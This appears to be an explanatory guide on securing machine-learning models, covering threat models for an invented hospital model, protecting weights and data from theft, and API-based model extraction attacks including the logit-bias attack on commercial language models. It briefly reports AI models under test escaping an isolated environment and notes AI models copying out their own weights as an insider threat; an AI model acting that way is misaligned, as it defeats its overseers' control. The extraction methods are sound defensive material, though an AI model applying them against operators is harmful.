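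These levels measure the evidence for an attack technique, not how often it is used. Queries that test whether a patient was in the training set look like any others, so the victim will rarely notice and there may never be an incident to record. The levels also describe techniques in general, so attackers having copied commercial models doesn't mean that anyone wants to copy a readmission model. The levels can also change quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases.

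The two catalogues share a limitation with ENISA's report, which leaves out threats to the supporting infrastructure. Vassilev and colleagues exclude attacks on the platforms that run AI systems because they treat them as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. ATLAS is broader, but its API entries concern what outsiders can learn by querying a system. An inventory built only from lists of AI attacks could therefore miss risks such as a stolen laptop.

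### Ranking the hospital's risks

The group rates each scenario for likelihood and harm. The ratings below are judgements about an invented case, so multiplying numerical scores would suggest a precision they don't have.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the training table from a test server or laptop | High | High |
| Someone reads the API logs | Medium | High |
| Staff paste patient details into a public chatbot | High | Medium |
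| The weight for a rare condition reveals what happened to the few patients who had it | Low | High, for a few people |
| A clinic, or the firm that supplies its software, reconstructs the 41 numbers | Medium | Low |
| Someone tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data | Low | Low |

The test copy comes first because developers make copies freely, and a single file exposes 20,000 people. The chatbot scenario is an example of what ANSSI calls shadow AI, the use of public AI tools without the IT department's approval. It happens easily, but each incident usually involves only a few patients.

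The rare condition is a less obvious risk. Suppose one of the 40 features marks a disease that only three of the 20,000 patients had, and all three came back within 30 days. Only those three records directly affect that feature's weight, so training pushes it up as far as the method allows. Anyone who sees the unusually large weight and knows the disease is rare can guess that the patients who had it returned to hospital. The group can easily prevent this by merging the feature with a broader one, and should do so before publishing or sharing the weights.

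Reconstructing the model ranks low on harm but is technically easy. Each unrounded answer gives an equation in the model's 41 unknown numbers, so a few dozen well-chosen queries are enough. The group would lose some licence fees, and no patient would be directly harmed unless the rare-condition problem remained.

Membership inference ranks last partly because the 41 numbers summarise 20,000 records, almost 500 per number, so one typical patient barely changes them. An attacker also needs the person's 40 values to run the test, and those values already describe a hospital stay. The ranking would be very different if the group had trained the model only on patients from an HIV clinic, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

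Severity scales can help here, but they can also send a problem to the wrong team. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), written for security reviews at Microsoft, rates model inversion "important" by default and "critical" if it exposes sensitive or personally identifiable data. It classes membership inference as a privacy issue and leaves the response to privacy staff, which is reasonable if they know about it. In a hospital where the data protection officer reviews consent forms and the security team reviews servers, the model might go untested.

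### A company with a large language model

The ranking is different for a company that sells access to a large language model. Much of its training text probably came from public web pages, so confirming that a certain page was in the data often harms nobody, though this doesn't apply to private or licensed text. The company's main worry is that a rival, who may have a valid account, will copy the model's abilities by distillation, which ATLAS counts as model extraction in the entry reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Extract AI Model*.

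The outputs are therefore an asset themselves, which is hardly true of a single readmission score. Marshall and colleagues suggest asking which customers can reach the model, whether they could build their own service on it, and how quickly the company could revoke their access. The weights also move to the top of the list of assets, because anyone who steals them gets all of the model's abilities at once.

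A language model also brings assets that the hospital lacks, such as the system prompt, which companies put effort into and may regard as a trade secret. However, Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. An operator should therefore assume that users can read the system prompt and keep passwords and customer names out of it. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest designing the system on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it. If the model can look up documents while answering, it should only be able to open those that the current user may see.

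Test results also need more protection here. Anyone who obtained a list of prompts that still get past the model's safeguards could use them to misuse the model, while leaking the hospital's list of poorly predicted patient groups would mostly cause embarrassment.

### Where threat models go wrong

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, and how. A common mistake is to list files and forget outputs. Marshall and colleagues recommend checking whether each way of querying the model could help someone learn about the training data or the model. Suppose doctors want to know why a patient scored highly, and the group adds an explanation to each answer. If the explanation states that three earlier admissions added 0.9 to the score, anyone can divide by three to get the weight, 0.3. One answer with five explanations could reveal five weights. The group might well have approved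 the change for transparency, without a security review.

An attacker may also be someone who already has access, although teams tend to picture a stranger. In the hospital example, those with the best access are the data scientists, the hosting company, the firm that monitors the logs, and the software suppliers. If one supplier provides patient-record software to six of the ten clinics, it may see the queries and answers of all six. ANSSI recommends mapping the whole supply chain, including the origin and processing of each dataset, and asking whether suppliers meet security standards. It also recommends checking that the organisation can take its data back, both contractually and technically. Marshall and colleagues count data providers, as well as open-source software, among third-party dependencies. The inventory should list each supplier as a possible attacker, even if an attack is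 unlikely.

Threat models also go out of date. Vassilev and colleagues warn that tests measure a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that new attacks, further training data or improved abilities can change the result. An update can change how sensitive the assets are without changing the model much. If the hospital group added a feature for treatment of drug addiction, the weights file would grow by only eight bytes, but every new log entry, test copy and clinic request would contain one of the most sensitive facts in a patient's file. The group should review the inventory on a fixed date each year, and whenever it retrains the model, adds a feature, changes what the API returns or takes on a supplier.

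## Protecting weights and training data from theft, from development to deletion

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights or training data, and will look for the least protected one. RAND, an American research organisation, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a less secure extra copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. Preventing theft therefore starts with keeping fewer copies and knowing who can access each one.

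### Leaks so far

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them publicly online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

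The owner of stolen weights can't revoke them like a stolen password, because every downloaded copy runs without contacting the owner. Asking websites to remove the file only slows new downloads. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which was $78 million for GPT-4 according to an estimate cited by RAND. RAND puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

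Both copies appear to have come from people authorized to have them, so a better firewall at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented the leaks.

The known cases from 2026 involve data and documents. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers, lost data in March through LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. According to Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite*, hackers first compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner, to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's publishing credentials. They then published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which were available for only 40 minutes, long enough to compromise Mercor.

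The extortion group Lapsus$ offered for sale 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reported that the data appeared to include identity documents and recordings of faces and voices, and that Mercor had not confirmed the leak's authenticity or size. Clubic reports that Mercor's customers, which are AI companies, feared the exposure of labelling instructions and data-selection criteria more than the exposure of personal data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor.

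The same month, Anthropic exposed internal files that included details of an unreleased model, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*, a default setting that made uploaded files public exposed nearly 3,000 documents. Neither incident is known to have exposed weights.

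These cases make theft look like the result of carelessness, partly because careless leaks are easy to discover. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

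| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | Multifactor authentication, access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
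| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve without more research and, probably, help from governments.

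For most organisations, the important step is from SL2 to SL3, because SL2 does not cover insiders. The hospital group with the readmission model needs some SL3 measures because staff could copy patient records, even if crime syndicates are not targeting it. It can skip others, such as sweeping the building for unauthorised devices.

### What governments and companies have adopted

The EU has a version of this approach for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice, released on July 10, 2025, that gives providers a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

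Companies that sign must write down which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The code defines the outsiders as a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. That is close to SL3 in RAND's report, which the code cites as relevant guidance. Companies must also list any other attackers they expect, so whether they plan for a foreign intelligence agency depends largely on their own assessment.

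The code's definition of insiders includes AI models that might copy their own weights out. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change. The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief could download the better model instead. The exemption makes sense for dangerous abilities but doesn't account for private data a weaker model may have memorised.

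Companies have also set their own rules. Anthropic's scaling policy requires stronger security when a model's abilities pass certain thresholds. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the stricter standard the company first applied in May 2025, which includes more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and company computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits traffic leaving the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits "preliminary". This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot tell from it how well the controls work.

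Later work has extended RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds five levels for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

### During development

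Developers often install software and try things out, so their laptops are a bad place for patient records or weights. These files can instead be kept in a separate development environment, a set of machines with no direct connection to the internet or the office network, where malware on a laptop cannot reach them. The drawback is that staff can no longer install a library from the web whenever they want one.

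To make it easier to spot real data that have ended up where they shouldn't be, the hospital group could add an invented patient with an unusual combination of values to each copy of its training table, then search laptops and test servers for those values. Using a different invented patient in each copy would show which copy had leaked.

Every separated environment needs some way to bring in software. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment through the service it used to install software and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

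Least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access it needs, limits what a stolen account can reach. It also takes administrative time and delays people who unexpectedly need more access. It usually fails gradually, as staff change jobs and keep their old permissions, so an access list that only grows is a warning sign. The EU code calls for a review of access to unreleased weights at least every six months.

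Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests letting researchers work through software that runs or adjusts the model without giving them the weights file. For example, a researcher who needs the model's answers to 5,000 test questions does not need to download a terabyte of weights.

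The main official source on protecting training data is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with two other US agencies and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It lists ten practices and covers in depth the risks from the data supply chain, deliberately poisoned data, and data drift, in which incoming data gradually change. These risks mostly concern whether the data are correct, so the list of practices is more useful to an organisation worried about theft.

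The agencies recommend classifying data by sensitivity and generally giving an AI system's outputs the same classification as its inputs. In the hospital, a risk score would then need the same protection as the patient record used to produce it. They also recommend data masking, which replaces sensitive values with realistic invented ones. A thief who copies a masked test table learns little about real patients, but developers may miss faults that only occur in real records, such as a discharge date before the admission date.

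The agencies also recommend cryptographic hashes, the file fingerprints that ETSI requires developers to publish for released model components. Hashes take very little computation and expose tampering, though they do not prevent copying. If a stolen file appears online and its hash matches one in the inventory, the owner knows it is an exact copy. A different hash does not rule out theft, because the thief may have changed the file slightly. The agencies recommend that the person who revises the data sign it digitally, to show who made each legitimate change.

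Supplier checks cover outside companies and outside software. For a company like Mercor, the customer should ask how it protects the data and how much it needs to hold. Once Mercor deletes files at a customer's request, they can no longer be stolen from it. Getting a supplier to hold less data takes negotiation, and the supplier may charge more or refuse. If the checks fail to prevent a breach, the customer often learns of it from the supplier or the press.

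The poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for 40 minutes, so anyone who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them. Waiting would also delay security fixes by a day, which is a reasonable tradeoff, but much longer delays are dangerous. RAND recounts that the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the fix came out.

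### Storing and using the weights

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. If the key is stored elsewhere, encryption protects against a thief who takes a disk or copies a storage server, but not against one who takes over an account with permission to decrypt. The EU code specifies encryption with at least 256-bit security and keys stored on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to hold them. It also says companies should decrypt weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

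Encryption slows modern machines only slightly. The larger risk is losing the key, because the owner then loses the model as well. The most obvious things to look for are forgotten unencrypted copies and requests for the key from machines that have no reason to use it.

Ordinary encryption does not protect weights while they are in use, because the processor has to read them. Confidential computing partly solves this problem by keeping the weights encrypted in memory and decrypting them only inside a protected area. The hardware proves which software is running there before the key is released. A cloud provider's administrator could then control the rest of the machine without being able to read the weights.

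RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next strategic step, though in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production. The EU code now lists it for use "as appropriate". It requires special hardware and engineering work. If the hardware cannot prove which software it is running, the key stays locked and the service will not start, so that failure is obvious, but a flaw in the chip itself might leave no sign.

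Two-person approval prevents any one person from copying the weights. A disgruntled engineer would need a colleague's help, and a hacker would need access to two accounts. The requirement slows legitimate work, particularly in an emergency at night. It fails when the second person approves everything, which appears in the records as approvals given within seconds. A security team can test for this by occasionally submitting a request that nobody should approve.

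### Limits on outgoing traffic

The large size of a modern model's weights gives the defender an advantage. The time needed to send a file is:

*time = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second*

At 100 megabits per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to send, so an attacker could start on Saturday morning and finish before anyone came to work on Monday. At one megabit per second, the same file takes about 93 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice.

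A text service can run with a low limit on outgoing data. One megabit per second is 125,000 bytes, or roughly 20,000 English words, every second. That is enough for about six million 300-word answers a day, ignoring the technical data sent with each answer. Images and video need far more capacity. RAND's experts had a heated debate about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that barely affects legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and harmful to that use. Part of the disagreement may stem from differences in what services send and how many customers they have.

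The limit has to apply to the combined traffic from all servers. If a company allows each of 100 servers one megabit per second, an attacker who controls all of them can send 100 megabits per second and steal the weights in 22 hours. The company also has to move weights itself, for example to a new data centre, and can't wait 93 days for that. It needs a faster route for approved transfers, and because that route becomes the obvious target for attackers, it is a good place to require two-person approval.

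Traffic limits don't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and they don't protect small files. At one megabit per second, a thief could copy out the hospital's 6.6-megabyte training table in under a minute and its 328 bytes of weights in less than three milliseconds. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression can make theft easier, and suggests also limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre.

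Slowing a theft also helps only if someone is monitoring for it. RAND notes that most sophisticated intruders go undiscovered for years, so 93 days might be plenty of time for them. A limit works best with an alarm on unusual traffic, though an attacker would respond by hiding the stolen data in traffic that looks normal.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method for detecting stolen weights hidden in a service's answers by checking those answers against the model's expected behaviour. The size of the deviations puts an upper bound on how much stolen data the answers could hide. The method assumes that an attacker has tampered with the servers, and it does not help if the model's normal answers reveal its weights.

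### Noticing a leak and responding

Logs record who opened, copied or changed a file. They don't prevent theft, but they can help staff cut it short and show afterwards what the thief took. They take up storage and, above all, the time of the people who read them. They also need protection from administrators, who might otherwise delete the evidence of their own copying. A log that has stopped recording can look much like one from a period without incidents, so the organisation should test its logging. For example, staff can copy a harmless file labelled as model weights to an unapproved machine and measure how long it takes for someone to contact them. RAND's SL4 measures include testing security through automated and manual attempts to steal the company's own weights.

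Britain's code of practice, the forerunner of the ETSI standard, requires system operators to include AI-specific attacks in their recovery plans, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). The plan should name who can shut down a service or cut off a supplier at night. Otherwise, the security team may spend the first hours of an attack looking for someone with the authority to act.

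Suppose the hospital group finds that an unknown person has copied its training table through a contractor's account. It should first block the account and save the logs before they are automatically deleted. It then needs to find out whether the thief reached the real table or a masked test copy, because the two call for different responses. If the records were real, EU data protection law generally requires it to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The hospital may also have to tell the patients, who cannot change their medical history as they could a password.

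If someone steals a model's weights, the owner should assume that the thief will keep a copy permanently. The thief may be able to extract secrets the model memorised, so the owner should replace any passwords or access keys that appeared in the training data. A bank whose fraud detector leaked also has to expect criminals to practise evading it. Retraining will help only partly, because a new model trained on the same data will probably share some of the old one's weaknesses.

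Signatories of the EU code must also send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of becoming aware that their model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Since nobody can get stolen weights back, resolving a theft means correcting the harm where possible and reducing the remaining risks.

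### Deletion

The ETSI standard took its end-of-life principle from the UK's code, where the government added it after a consultation. The EU code's security commitment applies until the company has published or securely deleted the weights. A retired model on a forgotten server is as useful to a thief as a current model of similar ability, and fewer people are probably watching it.

The NSA and its partners recommend cryptographic erasure, block erasure or overwriting for drives that held AI data. Cryptographic erasure destroys the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data in place. It is the quickest way to erase a one-terabyte file and its backups, but it works only on copies encrypted with that key. A copy that an engineer decrypted for an experiment remains readable.

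Training also leaves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved so that a crash does not waste the whole run. A company that saved 50 checkpoints of a one-terabyte model has 50 terabytes to delete, and the later checkpoints may be almost as capable as the finished model. The EU code calls for an internal registry of every device and location that stores weights, because without one a company can't be sure it has deleted every copy.

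Once a model is deleted, its owner can no longer rerun it to investigate a complaint. The owner may also have legal reasons to keep some records. Signatories to the EU code must keep certain documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but this documentation describes the model and its tests, so they can keep it without keeping the weights. To check that a deletion worked, the operator can ask the backup team to try to restore the model. If the team succeeds, a thief with access to the backups could too.

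## Recovering a model's parameters through its interface

A customer can sometimes work out a model's weights from its answers, without access to the file that holds them. Two answers are enough for the house-price formula, which has two weights. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) did the same to larger models on commercial services. They trained models in their own accounts with Amazon and BigML, a company that hosts models, then rebuilt them by sending queries as any customer could.

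### One equation per answer

The hospital group's readmission model ends by turning a score into a probability *p*. Anyone can reverse that step with a (natural) logarithm:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + b*

The attacker chose the features and can calculate the left side from the API's answer, so only the 40 weights and the constant *b* are unknown. Each answer gives one linear equation in these 41 unknowns. If none of the equations follows from the others, 41 answers are enough to solve for all the unknowns.

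Suppose the attacker invents a patient whose features are all zero, and the API returns 0.268941. The logarithm of 0.268941/0.731059 is −1, so *b* is −1. The attacker then changes the number of earlier admissions from zero to one. The API returns 0.331812, and the same calculation gives −0.7, so the weight for earlier admissions is 0.3. The attacker can recover the rest of the model with 39 more queries, one for each remaining feature.

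An attacker can use real patients instead of invented ones. A clinic that scores 20 real patients a day has more than 41 answers by the third day, and none of its queries look unusual. Learning about rare features takes longer this way. If three in 20,000 patients have a certain disease, the clinic will wait 333 working days on average to see one of them, whereas a single query with an invented patient reveals the disease's weight.

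Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions trained on a range of public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data, so a model trained on the records of 20 million patients would be as easy to copy as one trained on 20,000.

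Amazon's service made the attack slightly harder by sorting numbers into bins before the model used them. The researchers varied one feature at a time until the output jumped, which showed them where each bin ended, and then solved the equations as before. Extracting a model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and 15 cents.

For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, the equations have no closed-form solution, so the researchers trained a copy until its probabilities matched the original's. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

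Decision trees, which sort each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, need a different method because their outputs don't follow a smooth formula. Each path ends at a leaf, and the leaf's confidence score often identifies it. By changing one feature at a time and watching for a new score, the researchers mapped a 26-leaf tree on BigML in 1,150 queries. BigML accepted queries with some features missing, which helped.

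### Rounded answers and bare labels

If the hospital's API rounded its answers to two decimals, it would return 0.27 and 0.33 in the example above, and the attacker would calculate a weight of 0.286 instead of 0.3. The attacker could then ask about a patient with ten earlier admissions, get 0.88, and improve the estimate to 0.299. Rounding hides more when the risk is close to 0 or 1, because the API would return 0.00 for both 0.004 and 0.001. An attacker can avoid this by choosing patients with moderate risk.

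In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding scores to four or five decimals did nothing to protect models that choose among several classes. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than attacks that use only labels. Rounding to three or four decimals seriously disrupted the attack on most of the decision trees, probably because more leaves then had the same score.

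If an API returns only "follow-up" or "no follow-up", the attacker has no probability to put into the equation. They can still find two invented patients who differ in one feature and get opposite labels, test a patient halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. Ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. A patient on the boundary between the two labels has a score equal to the cut-off, so enough such patients again give a set of equations.

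However, an attacker can never learn the scale of the weights from labels alone. If the hospital's cut-off is a risk of 0.5, doubling every weight and *b* leaves every label unchanged. The attacker's copy therefore sorts patients exactly as the hospital's model does, but the attacker can't use it to distinguish a risk of 60% from one of 90%.

For simple two-class models, this attack took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with full probabilities. Another method needs fewer queries. It trains a substitute model, queries the API on the inputs where the substitute's predictions are least certain, and repeats. The substitutes matched the original models on over 99% of test inputs after 827 queries on average. Small neural networks needed about 108,200 queries for similar agreement, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attack would be cheaper than paying for the service honestly.

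### Exact copies of small neural networks

Cryptographers have since developed more precise attacks on networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, the output of a neuron that computes max(0, 2*x* − 6) stays at zero until *x* reaches 3, then rises by 2 for each unit of *x*. An attacker who finds the bend at 3 and measures the slope of 2 can calculate both parameters. In a whole network, the attacker must find many bends and work out which neuron causes each one.

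By 2020, researchers had recovered models' parameters using access to the raw scores. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first attack that in theory needs only labels to recover a functionally equivalent network, meaning one that gives the same output for every input. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters.

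That network was less complicated than its size suggests. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reports that the tests used at most four neurons, so nearly all the parameters must have been connections to the inputs. The same paper presents a method that works out the weights from the shape of the boundary between labels. The method's running time grows as a power of the network's size, not exponentially.

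*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that hard-label extraction is not always polynomial. Some neurons are almost always on, so an attacker rarely observes them switching off. Even one such neuron can block the attack, and observing the switch becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The paper proposes cross-layer extraction as a way around this problem.

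Work continued in September 2026. *Normal Alignment* (2026) removes the exponential search from the step that determines on which side of its bend each neuron is active. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) works on the same step as part of a complete attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the attacker knows how the network is laid out.

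### The last layer of a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer turns that list into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. The last layer is a table of weights with a row for each token and a column for each number in the hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, this table has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns.

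Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the difference in size between the hidden state and the vocabulary. A toy model with two hidden numbers and four tokens shows how the attack works:

| Token | Last-layer weights (secret) | Logits for prompt A | Logits for prompt B | Logits for prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
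| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| sat | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ran | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The secret hidden states are (1, 2) for prompt A, (3, 1) for B and (−1, 3) for C. The logit of "ran" for prompt A, for example, is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

The attacker sees only the logits. In every row, the number for C is twice the number for A minus the number for B. Any further prompt would also produce a weighted sum of columns A and B, because the hidden state contains only two numbers. The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums give all the others. Here the rank is 2, which tells the attacker the size of the hidden state.

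Columns A and B also reveal the last layer's weights, but multiplied by an unknown 2-by-2 matrix. In both columns, the logit of "sat" is the sum of the logits of "cat" and "dog", just as its weights are the sum of theirs. More queries can't identify the matrix, because a model with doubled last-layer weights and halved hidden states would give the same answers.

With real models, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the columns vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where the variation drops sharply. This gave the right size, to within one, for five of the six open models they tested. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768 because the model barely uses the other 11 dimensions.

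### Attacks on commercial models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a "logit bias".

An attacker could combine the two features by adding a large bias to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already the likeliest. The gaps between the log-probabilities, corrected for the bias, equal the gaps between the original logits. The attacker could then move through the vocabulary four tokens at a time. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models:

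| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones after allowing for the mixing matrix. To keep the weights secure, the researchers didn't extract the last layers of the other three models, and they deleted their data afterwards.

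Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness. Both companies changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, which prevented the attack or made it more expensive.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the weakness at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the variation among them drop off between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count. This is much weaker evidence than confirmation from the developer, though the work cost under $1,000 and needed no help from OpenAI.

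Later work has recovered more of the same layer. Many models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. The last layer stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm that fits the ellipsoid to a model's log-probabilities, which also recovers the parameters of the rescaling step.

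Log-probabilities show only the gaps between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) recovers the original logits by exploiting the limited precision of computer arithmetic. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.04 to 1.23 gives 1.27, but adding it to 123 still gives 123. Similarly, the effect of a logit bias depends on the size of the logit, and the attacker can detect this from the token the model chooses.

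The attack worked on 11 public models. On the small model Qwen3-0.6B, it succeeded for all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for running language models. An API that returns only text can therefore still leak exact logits if it accepts a logit bias.

### Why the attacks stop there

No published attack of this kind recovers a whole large model. In the small LLaMA model, the last layer holds about 131 million of the 7 billion weights, or 2%. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) states that researchers don't expect to copy a multi-billion-parameter model through queries, and that recovering the layer beneath the last one is an open problem.

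An attacker who has the last layer can calculate the hidden states, apart from the unknown mixing, and so knows roughly what the layer underneath produced. But that layer is nonlinear, and the attacker doesn't know its inputs. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to it.

The methods for ReLU networks, which usually start from the input, have different problems with language models. They find bends by changing an input very slightly. An attacker can ask about a house of 50.001 square metres instead of 50, but can't make a similarly small change to a token. Language models also contain components that these attacks can't handle, such as attention, which combines information from different parts of a text. Most language models use functions other than ReLU, they are far larger than any network that researchers have extracted, and their APIs return numbers of limited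 precision.

These obstacles apply to known methods and do not prove that extraction is impossible. Before 2024, nobody had extracted any exact parameters from a commercial language model. An operator with very valuable weights should therefore check regularly for new attacks, even though Carlini and colleagues could identify no immediate practical consequences of losing a model's last layer.

### Returning less

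ENISA advises operators to reduce the information in a model's output as much as possible, for example by returning the predicted class without its probability. It also warns that "in many cases, research has shown that minimal information is sufficient to mount attacks", and that attackers may get around the restriction by sending more queries.

The results above support both the advice and the warning. Hiding the probabilities made simple models about 50 times as expensive to extract, but this raised the cost only from a few cents to a few dollars.

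The effect on honest users depends on how they use the answers. Few doctors would treat a risk of 0.27 differently from one of 0.269, so two decimal places would probably satisfy the clinics. Labels without probabilities would be a real loss, because a clinic with 15 flagged patients and ten follow-up places couldn't tell which patients most needed a place. ENISA also suggests varying the amount of information by type of user. The hospital group could give unrounded probabilities only to the staff who check the model's accuracy.

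Operators of language models have more options, most of which Carlini and colleagues discuss:

| Control | Effect on last-layer extraction | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Blocks the methods known in 2024 | Customers lose a way to steer the text |
| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | Blocks the attack | Customers can ban words but not adjust their likelihood |
| Forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request | Makes the attack about ten times as expensive | Customers can't combine the two features |
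| Add random noise to the logits | Blocks the attack if there is enough noise | Answers may get worse |
| Limit biased queries for each prompt | Hides the hidden size if it is above a chosen threshold | The operator must pool records of all users' queries |
| Add fake dimensions to the last layer | Makes the model look wider than it is | Very small changes to the outputs |

Removing logit bias may not be a permanent solution. Carlini and colleagues suggest that other settings, such as those that control randomness, could also leak logits over many queries.

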